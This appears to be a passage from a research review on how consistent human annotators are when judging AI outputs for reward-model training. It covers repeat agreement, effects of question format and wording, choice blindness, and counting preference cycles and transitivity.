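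Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs in which one person scored very similar material, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. The 19.9% is not a repeat error rate, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. In most of the others, the participant had scored two different replies and may have liked one more. The researchers classified the 44 cases in which both the reply and the model were the same. They found 25 non-attitudes (including the greeting), 14 constructed preferences, and four mistakes in doing the task, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The remaining case was a genuine but unsettled view on whether someone who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

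These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. If hundreds of participants gave the same greeting the same score twice, none of them would appear among the 44.

The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, partly on the basis of content. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual ones as non-attitudes, but none of the other 18 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues see this strong association between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they classified the cases. Their main concern is value-laden questions, yet only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and they classed none of those as non-attitudes.

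Participants may have scored some of the repeats at the same time. In one case, a participant thanked the model for "very helpful advice" and gave identical replies about investing money scores of 100 and 50. The participant's message didn't mention investing, so the two replies probably came from the same point in one conversation, where PRISM showed two replies from one model side by side. Someone who sees the same text twice on one screen might move only one slider, or assume that the scores are supposed to differ. Where the repeats did come from separate conversations, earlier messages could justify different scores for the same reply.

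The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but the overall rate was only 19.9%. The two figures may describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers list 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, which is much closer to the median. The gap could also arise if people with few pairs were much less consistent than people with many, but this is less likely.

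The larger set may consist mainly of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four replies to each opening prompt would give six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 in total. If that is where the pairs come from, the 54.9% mostly reflects participants following Kirk and colleagues' instruction to score better replies higher. Either way, the 56.4% is not good evidence that the typical annotator contradicts herself on more than half of repeated questions.

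### Why some annotators look stable

Other recent studies report much steadier annotators. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were overall, in form and in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated three of the pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the answers swapped. The second rating matched the first in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

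Professional translators were also fairly consistent when they scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100 in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). When a translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the test condition. Scores from two different translators differed by 13.4 to 20 points.

| Study | What people judged | Time between judgements | Result |
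|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for hard language items | Two weeks | 74.2% same label |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI replies they preferred | Three days | 68.0% same side |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two AI answers, 1 to 5 | At least 12 other items | 67–79% same rating, all within one point |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Quality of a translation, 0 to 100 | Within one campaign | 5.5–14.1 points apart on average |

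Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measure consistency. Qiu and colleagues' annotators gave exactly the same overall rating 67% of the time, about as often as people in the memory study preferred the same reply, but they look stable because their changes were small. Small changes do little harm to a reward model trained on the ratings themselves, but if a developer turns the ratings into choices, a one-point change can reverse the order of two answers of similar quality. Likewise, the 15-point gap that counts as inconsistent in PRISM is only slightly larger than the average gap for professional translators in their least consistent condition.

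The task probably explains more. Qiu and colleagues told their annotators to judge only how alike the answers were, not which was better, and the translators had to mark specific errors before giving a score. In both cases, people could go back to the text and find the same evidence again. Someone who is asked which reply she would rather receive has to decide what matters to her, and she may decide differently next time. But even a task that sounds objective can produce unstable labels. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed more than a quarter of their labels when they judged a second time whether one sentence follows from another.

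There is little evidence that clearer scales make repeated scores more consistent. When Zouhar and colleagues gave translators better instructions and described what each range of scores meant, the average gap between repeated scores fell only from 5.9 to 5.5 points, well within the margin of error. The gap was 9.7 points when different translators used the same improved instructions on a wider set of translations. The choice of translators and translations seems to have mattered more than the wording of the scale.

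Time may also matter, because the steadier annotators in Qiu and colleagues' study repeated their judgements within a session, while the less steady ones in the other two studies waited days or weeks. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, repeat agreement differed across four tasks after the same two-week interval, so the task matters even when the delay doesn't vary. But none of the four studies compared judgements of similarity and preference after the same delay. An experiment that did so, with the same people and pairs, would show how much of the gap comes from the task and how much from time.

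## Changing the form of the question

A repeat test asks an annotator the same question again. She could answer consistently and still contradict herself when a developer asks for ratings instead of choices, or rewords a prompt. Researchers can check for this by asking the same person for the same judgement in two forms.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between pairs of gambles and also put a price on each gamble. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people choose the likely win but name a higher price for the long shot. Few do the reverse. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the prize. Careless mistakes would tend to produce reversals in both directions, so the lopsided pattern is good evidence that the form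 of the question affected the answers.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that wording also changes people's choices. People choose differently when they hear a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% mortality rate. Slovic concluded that people construct many of their preferences while answering.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can still use some constructed preferences. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But when her answer depends on the wording or layout of the annotation form, the reward model learns about the form instead of the outputs.

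### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Others compared two answers and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a preference for the first answer. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave different results 59.4% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables show the reverse.)

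That figure sounds as if people contradict themselves more often than not. Regrouping the results gives a milder picture.

| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% |
| Favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most mismatches involve a tie in one format. Outright reversals make up 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of the pairs for which both formats produced a preference, compared with the 50% expected from coin-tossing. Ties are also less harmful than reversals, because Bansal and colleagues dropped tied comparisons before training. A tie therefore removes one training example, whereas a reversal trains the reward model toward the opposite preference.

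The rating scale probably created many of the ties. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few whole numbers to separate them. If the researchers rounded average ratings before comparing them, as they did when they measured agreement between annotators, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both round to 6 and count as a tie.

A bigger problem with reading the result as self-contradiction is that no annotator judged in both formats. Of the 26 annotators, 13 gave ratings and the other 13 made comparisons. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants reversed their own preferences, but a reversal here could mean that the two groups had different tastes.

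Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined comparisons of three others, giving a full point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table combines three people's answers on both sides, which should remove some noise and raise agreement. The format may therefore still have had some effect, but the human data don't show how large it was.

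GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgement, so differences between people can't explain its results. Its ratings and comparisons did not match for 58% of 42,000 pairs. Among the pairs where it had a preference in both formats, the preference reversed in 38%. This is better evidence that format matters, though only for one old language model.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from annotators who saw both answers together. The choices implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings 58% of the time, almost exactly as often as the comparisons did. The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. That is plausible, but two noisy sets of ratings would also differ often, and the researchers didn't collect the separate ratings a second time to find out how often.

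A real format effect should consistently favour one kind of answer, as it did with the gambles. The researchers' examples don't show such a pattern. Raters favoured the denser answer in one example but marked down an answer for being dense in another, where the people making comparisons preferred it and found the alternative dull. Length doesn't reveal a pattern either, since the preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length.

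### A closer match, with paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people judge in both formats, though they judged paintings and not AI outputs. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings. (Zhao and colleagues write that Bansal and colleagues also used the same annotators for both tasks, which is a mistake.)

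The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. All five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs, against 28.7% when the researchers converted each expert's ratings into choices. Differences in how the experts used the scale probably explain part of the gap. The share of extreme scores, 1s and 5s, ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. An expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s will give the same score to many paintings that another expert scores differently.

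Comparisons were much slower, taking about 108 of the experts' 115 hours of work. The experts also did all their ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Still, the advantage of comparisons remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements in each format.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often an expert's choices contradicted her own ratings, and the higher agreement between experts doesn't show this. Anyone could calculate it from the raw judgements, which they plan to release. They also had each expert repeat 30 comparisons, and repeat agreement ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. If experts contradicted their own ratings much more often than they changed their answers to repeated comparisons, the format would be the likely cause.

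### Which model looks better

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format changes which trained model wins. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to a prompt. People judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over Alpaca answers picked at random.

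| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compare | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The researchers conclude that each format favours the model trained on it. With 553 instructions, the margin of error on a win rate is about four points, so the ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead in the other column is more convincing. Perhaps the comparisons instead trained a better reward model, and the ratings were too coarse to show it, since each tie counts as half a win and pulls the scores together.

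The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and again when the researchers changed the training method or the reward model, which counts against that explanation. In either case, the comparison-trained model's gain was more than twice as large when people compared answers as when they rated them. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could easily overestimate an improvement.

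The questions people answer before giving a rating also affect the rating. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people score summaries, how-to guides and product descriptions for overall quality. A second group checked the same texts for errors such as repetition or false claims before scoring their quality. The second group's scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error.

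The checklist also changed the ranking of the five sources of text. Without it, the language model Falcon 40B came first, with an average of 3.79 out of 5, and the reference texts supplied with the datasets came third. With it, another model, MPT 30B, came first with 3.77, and the reference texts came last. Many of the gaps are only a few hundredths of a point, so the exact order means little. The checklist can bias scores, but it may also make them more accurate, because people look for mistakes before scoring. A developer has to decide whether to measure how good a text is or how good it seems to a casual reader.

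### The same request in other words

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers used software to look for prompts with similar meanings. They found only seven pairs, and one researcher judged three of these to be equivalent. In 281 cases, the same person rated both prompts in an equivalent pair, and in 47 of these (16.7%) the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

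In the most extreme case, one person rated one prompt 100 and another 0, though both were requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits. The first mentioned overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

The results for the three pairs look quite different from each other:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Ratings over 30 points apart |
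|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

If wording pushes people in one direction, the average rating should move. For the reactor prompts it fell by 14.9 points, which suggests that wording had an effect. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings, but the average barely changed because their shifts cancelled out. Ordinary unreliability would produce this pattern, but so could wording that pushed different people in opposite directions. Repeating some prompts unchanged would have helped distinguish these explanations.

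The pairs may also not be equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about degrees common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. In the reactor pair, the second prompt is a request to maximise power output, which a reader could take for a legitimate engineering goal. Someone who rates it lower may be responding to a difference in meaning.

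Carelessness probably accounts for some of the large gaps. In the four pairs where the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, people rated the worse prompt at least 15 points less harmful than the other in about 8% of cases. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with 15 people and two pairs of reworded prompts. One pair showed a statistically significant shift in ratings. The average shift across the two pairs was 17.7 points, yet only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the survey adds little evidence.

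The style of an answer can also affect judgements. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write assertively, crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the outputs, while the researchers' careful check found them in 24.6%. For outputs in a cautious style, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore found errors more than half as often as the researchers in cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

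Developers can also reword questions to make clear what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One clip might have the higher score so far while the other shows better decisions, so someone asked to choose between them could reasonably choose either.

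Changing only the question brought people's choices closer to the standard the learning method assumed, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better, although in a follow-up, people trained on one standard didn't apply it in a new task, possibly because the training was too tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied sequences of moves, where these standards can favor different choices, so the results may not apply to a choice between two single chatbot answers.

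### Swapping the answer after the choice

Another experiment changes what people believe they chose. In earlier work on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to preference data. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, workers saw one answer labeled as their selection and were asked to explain the choice in writing. Four times per worker, the labeled answer was the one they had rejected. Workers did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), compared with 87% in the original study of faces.

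One worker chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus, the "morning star", came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The worker praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% overstates how many people were fooled. A swap counted as noticed only if the worker wrote that they had not chosen the answer shown, so a worker who criticised that answer without saying this counted as not noticing. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation. Paid workers may also hesitate to tell a researcher that the website is broken.

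The written reasons support this more cautious reading. Only 21% drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". So in about a third of the swaps, people seem to have kept their original reason even though they didn't object.

Poor memory for text could explain much of the effect. The workers had just read two short, unfamiliar answers to the same prompt, and the page then showed them one answer without the other and without a label for the side it had been on. Someone can have a clear preference while reading and forget a moment later which sentence belonged to which answer. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

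More importantly, an ordinary annotation system records the click before any swap could take place and doesn't replace the recorded choice afterwards. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference data. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent still corrupt the training data, but that would be true only if the system replaced their recorded choice. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers on screen and that most don't ask for written reasons.

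The experiment matters more for developers who use written reasons to check their data. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator chose the answer for that reason, or even that she chose it at all. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, shoppers favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position. Swaps could also affect later judgements. In earlier studies of faces, people went on to prefer the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. Wu didn't test whether this happens with chatbot answers. Doing so would require showing the workers the same pairs again.

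### What annotators believe about the system

Annotators' choices can also depend on what they think the AI system is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but the long road is safer for a system that will copy the route imperfectly, even if the car in the clip annotators see handled the cliff road without trouble.

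To test whether people think this way, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, then about 65% of the time the one who saw the crash will be more cautious, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

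The researchers analyzed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, to remove careless responses. But the videos may have affected confidence as well as preferences, in which case the groups' remaining answers aren't fully comparable. Seeing the crash might also have made people cautious about driving in general. When the researchers asked which skills the car still needed to learn, people who had seen the crash raised more safety concerns, but this doesn't rule out a general fear of accidents.

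A belief about the car's abilities is relevant to the choice, unlike a change of wording, so changing one's answer because of it isn't incoherent. But a wrong belief can still cause problems. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, and generated preferences from different assumptions about how often it would move at random. When the agent made no random moves, it scored an average of 7.92 with preferences generated by assuming none, and 3.47 with preferences generated by assuming half its moves would be random. When half its moves were random, assuming none led to the lower average score, −8.45 against −7.36, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs.

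Pooled data can therefore contain conflicting choices from annotators who want the same thing but have different ideas of what the system can do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's current behaviour before they start. A sample that hid the system's failures would also shift their choices, but in a misleading direction.

Annotators' answers also depend on what they think the task is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, an annotator might enjoy a sarcastic reply but reject it because she doesn't want a chatbot to be sarcastic with everyone. If the instructions only ask which reply is better, she has to guess whether the developer wants to know what she likes or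 how she thinks the system should behave.

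## Counting cycles in choices

Repeating or rewording a question checks one judgement at a time. An annotator can pass both checks and still make circular choices, like the person comparing flats who chose A over B, B over C and C over A. To find a cycle like this, researchers need the same annotator to compare all three pairs in a set of three outputs.

### How to count them

Suppose an annotator compares *n* answers to one prompt, two at a time, until she has picked a winner from every pair. The number of three-way cycles depends only on how often each answer won. In a consistent triple, exactly one answer beats the other two. In a cycle, no answer does, because each wins once and loses once. An answer with *w* wins beats both members of *w* × (*w* − 1) / 2 pairs, so adding up this figure for all the answers gives the number of consistent triples. The rest are cycles, which gives the formula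 used by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*:

*cycles = number of triples − sum over answers of wins × (wins − 1) / 2*

The number of triples is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6, so four answers make four triples. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The answers have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so A and B contribute one consistent triple each, and C and D contribute none. The other two triples, A-B-D and A-C-D, are cycles. Both depend on the choice of D over A. If the annotator had chosen A instead, her choices would have formed a perfect ranking, so a single mistaken choice can turn half the triples into cycles.

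Random choices produce a cycle in one triple out of four on average, because three comparisons have eight possible outcomes and two of them are cycles. A dataset in which 80% of triples are transitive is therefore only slightly more coherent than random choices, which would make 75% transitive.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence:

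*coefficient = 1 − cycles / largest possible number of cycles*

The largest possible number of three-way cycles is *n*(*n*² − 1) / 24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4) / 24 when it is even. For four answers it is 2, so the annotator above gets a coefficient of 0, the lowest possible, although one different click would have given her a perfect 1. The coefficient is hard to compare between sets of different sizes because random clicks give an average of 0.5 with four answers and 0.25 with ten, and the average approaches 0 as the number of answers grows. With only four answers, random clicks produce no cycles 37.5% of the time, so a test on small sets has to combine many prompts.

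Comparing every pair takes 6 judgements for four answers and 190 for twenty. Pokharel and colleagues show that a random sample of pairs also gives an unbiased estimate, as long as researchers count only the triples for which they have all three choices. But an annotator who judges half the pairs among twenty answers completes only about 142 of the 1,140 triples.

The sampling must not depend on an annotator's earlier choices. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes software that would save time by skipping the question about A and C once an annotator has preferred A to B and B to C, but data collected this way can't contain a cycle.

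### Cycles in repeated choices

The count takes each click at face value, but the same annotator might click differently next time. Stochastic transitivity deals with this by setting conditions on the chance of each choice. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines a weak, a moderate and a strong version. If evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the conditions require the following:

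| Condition | Chance of choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60%, the smaller of the two figures |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70%, the larger of the two figures |
| Bradley–Terry model | Exactly 77.8% |

Any choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model also satisfy the strong version, but the reverse is not true. For example, if evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time, and do the same for B over C and A over C, their choices satisfy the strong version but do not fit Bradley–Terry. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such preferences as transitive but with a cyclic component. The cyclic component shifts the percentages from what scores would predict, but not enough to reverse any majority.

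Researchers can count cycles with one judgement per pair, but testing any of these conditions requires repeated judgements of every pair. For the weak version, they only need to know whether each pair's percentage is above or below 50%. Even so, if the true figure is 60%, a hundred judgements leave a margin of error of about ten points. The strong version requires comparing percentages with each other. If A beats C 65% of the time when it should be at least 70%, researchers would need about 670 judgements of each pair for the difference to barely reach statistical significance.

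Nobody can judge the same two answers hundreds of times without remembering them, so researchers who study people usually pool the choices of many evaluators. The pooled choices may then form a cycle even when no single evaluator's choices do, as in Liu and colleagues' example of evaluators with three different rankings.

Language models are easier to question repeatedly than people are. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare all 1,225 pairs among 50 items, such as jokes or people in a moral dilemma. Asking about each pair in four wordings and both orders took at least 9,800 answers per model and task. They found larger violations of the strong version than a single set of scores with independent random noise could explain.

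### Why ties complicate the count

Many annotation forms let people call two answers equal. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that allowing ties raises the number of kinds of triple from two to seven. Three of the seven are inconsistent. The first is the ordinary cycle. In the second, A equals B and B equals C, but A beats C. In the third, A equals B and B beats C, but C beats A. With ties, the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four answers rises from two to four, and Kendall's formula no longer works.

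Some of these inconsistencies are less troubling than others. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, an annotator may reasonably rate A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but notice the larger difference between A and C. Unlike the preferences in an ordinary cycle, hers still fit a set of scores, as long as "equal" means "too close to tell apart".

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had online workers judge which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each, collected at least three judgements per pair, and combined them by majority vote. The share of transitive triples was 96% when workers had to pick a winner, but only 75% when they could also answer "equivalent".

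| Ties in the triple | Share transitive |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One | 90% |
| Two or three | 32% |

Hui and Berberich conclude that transitivity does not hold in general when workers can declare ties. But a triple with exactly two ties is inconsistent by definition, so the 32% is the share of bottom-row triples that have a third tie. That row accounts for about four fifths of all failures, and most of these could come from small differences that people notice only when they add up.

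### What people do when they judge text

The 96% for forced choices is well above the 75% expected by chance. With 12 documents, there could be at most 70 cycles per query. The average was 8, which gives a coefficient of 0.89. The worst query had 21 cycles and a coefficient of 0.70. The documents probably made the task easier than a typical comparison of chatbot answers. Hui and Berberich chose four documents from each of three grades of relevance, so 48 of the 66 pairs for each query contained documents of different grades.

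Individual judges' choices were transitive even more often in earlier work that Hui and Berberich review. Six trained judges compared every pair of documents, and 99% of their triples were transitive, with at least 98% for each judge. In the online experiment, different workers usually judged the three pairs in a triple, so transitivity depended on agreement between people. Majority voting could also have hidden inconsistencies in individual workers' choices.

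People have also compared arguments, which are more like chatbot answers because no relevance grade determines which is better. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked annotators which of two short arguments most people would prefer in support of a position, such as banning fossil fuels. About 16 people judged each pair. Of the 892 triples of arguments in which all three pairs were judged, 96.2% were transitive, which leaves about 34 cycles.

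This result also comes from fairly easy comparisons. The researchers had scored every argument from 0 to 1, by the share of people who would recommend it, and they paired only arguments whose scores differed by at least 0.2. The highest-scored and lowest-scored arguments in a complete triple therefore differed by at least 0.4. Even so, the argument with the higher score won only 75% of the pairs.

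Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took 25 to 35 arguments on each of 32 topics from debate websites. They had five workers judge every pair within a topic rather than a selection, almost 17,000 pairs in all. They then added the results to a graph one pair at a time, dropping any pair that would complete a cycle. When they left out ties, they dropped an average of 35 of the remaining pairs per topic, or about 9%. When they included ties, they dropped 132, or about 26%.

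These percentages can't be compared with the share of cyclic triples, because one choice can create many cycles, as D over A did in the example above, and the loops could involve more than three arguments. The method also merges equal arguments into one, so if A equals B and B equals C, a preference for A over C counts as a loop. Habernal and Gurevych then used this procedure to clean their data, so the cleaned data contain no cycles.

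### Can cycles replace repeated questions?

Amidei proposes using transitivity to measure how consistent annotators are with themselves. Repeating questions can also measure this, but it takes extra time, and the annotator may be more tired or careless when answering again. Checking transitivity requires no extra questions if she already judges all three pairs in some triples. The measure is a version of kappa in which the share of transitive triples replaces the observed agreement.

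Random choices would be transitive 75% of the time when forced, and 48% of the time when ties are allowed and each of the three options is picked equally often. Amidei considers 75% too high for the measure to be useful with forced choices, and suggests that it may explain why Hui and Berberich found forced choices more transitive. It can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remains after correcting for chance: Hui and Berberich's results give a kappa of 0.84 for forced choices and 0.52 with ties.

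If an annotator has a settled ranking and clicks the wrong answer with probability *e* on every pair, a triple forms a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). This is half the probability that she changes her answer when asked the same question twice. The 74.4% repeat agreement in the experiment on offensive text would then correspond to cycles in 12.8% of triples.

But mistakes are usually more common on close pairs. Suppose the annotator errs 15% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, but never confuses A with C. A cycle then occurs only if she gets both close pairs wrong, which happens about 2% of the time. If asked again, she would change about a quarter of her answers on close pairs, yet about 98% of her triples would be transitive. The high transitivity rates for documents and arguments are therefore compatible with the much lower repeat agreement that other researchers have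 found.

An annotator could also be perfectly transitive but completely unstable. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a new random ranking for each test and answers every question according to it. Its answers within a test never form a cycle, but repeating the test on another day would show that they change.

The opposite can happen when the question is vague. Amidei points out that someone might judge one pair of sentences by grammar and another by fluency, and so produce a cycle even if their judgments are stable. Amidei therefore considers the measure less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality. Annotators of AI outputs usually judge overall quality. A cycle in their choices is still a problem for training, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently next time.

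### Little evidence on chatbot answers

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often one person's choices among three AI answers to the same prompt form a cycle. The closest evidence is probably Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, which found a small cyclic component, but it compared whole models and pooled votes from many people and prompts.

Large datasets have not filled the gap. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but reports cycle rates only for three AI judges (4.7% to 15.3%). Much of the human data can't contain cycles, because the largest source infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It treats one comment as better than another if the first was posted later and still got a higher score, so the preferences always follow the order of the scores, as they do in pairs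 built from ratings.

Researchers developing training methods for cyclic preferences have had to work around a lack of data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that preferences between AI outputs combine a general ranking with cycles, and illustrates this with the board game Stratego, where some pieces beat each other in a circle.

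*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) goes further and tests a method on cyclic data, but it constructs the cycles from existing ratings of answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, changing the quality from one comparison to the next. A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. This is a reasonable test of whether a method can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose this way when asked for an overall preference.

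The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. If 100 people each compared all three pairs among three answers to each of ten prompts, they would make 3,000 comparisons and complete 1,000 triples, enough to estimate a cycle rate of 5% to within about 1.5 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if a few people produced most of the cycles.

### The economists' test

Economists have a related test for choices made under a budget. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week, an apple costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and she buys four apples and two loaves. In the second week, an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves.

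Her second basket would have cost $8 in the first week, so she apparently preferred the first basket to the second plus $2. But in the second week the first basket would have cost $8, and she chose the second. If she always prefers having more to having less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions. A basket is revealed preferred to every other basket the shopper could have afforded when she chose it. The relation also extends through chains of purchases, so if basket A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. Under the axiom, if A is revealed preferred to B, she must never buy B when A costs strictly less.

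In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the value of the guarantee that such a function exists whenever choices satisfy the axiom. No further test of the same data can then show that the choices are inconsistent with maximising a utility function, though the function could still represent terrible goals.

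Afriat's efficiency index measures how inconsistent a set of choices is. We count a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a given fraction of the budget, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of what she spent. An index of 0.95 would mean that the contradictions disappear if we allow her to waste 5% of her budget.

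*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this index to compare GPT-3.5 with 347 people. In each of four areas, including risk and food, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. Its average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's. But its consistency dropped significantly when the researchers expressed the same prices differently or replaced the free division with 11 fixed options.

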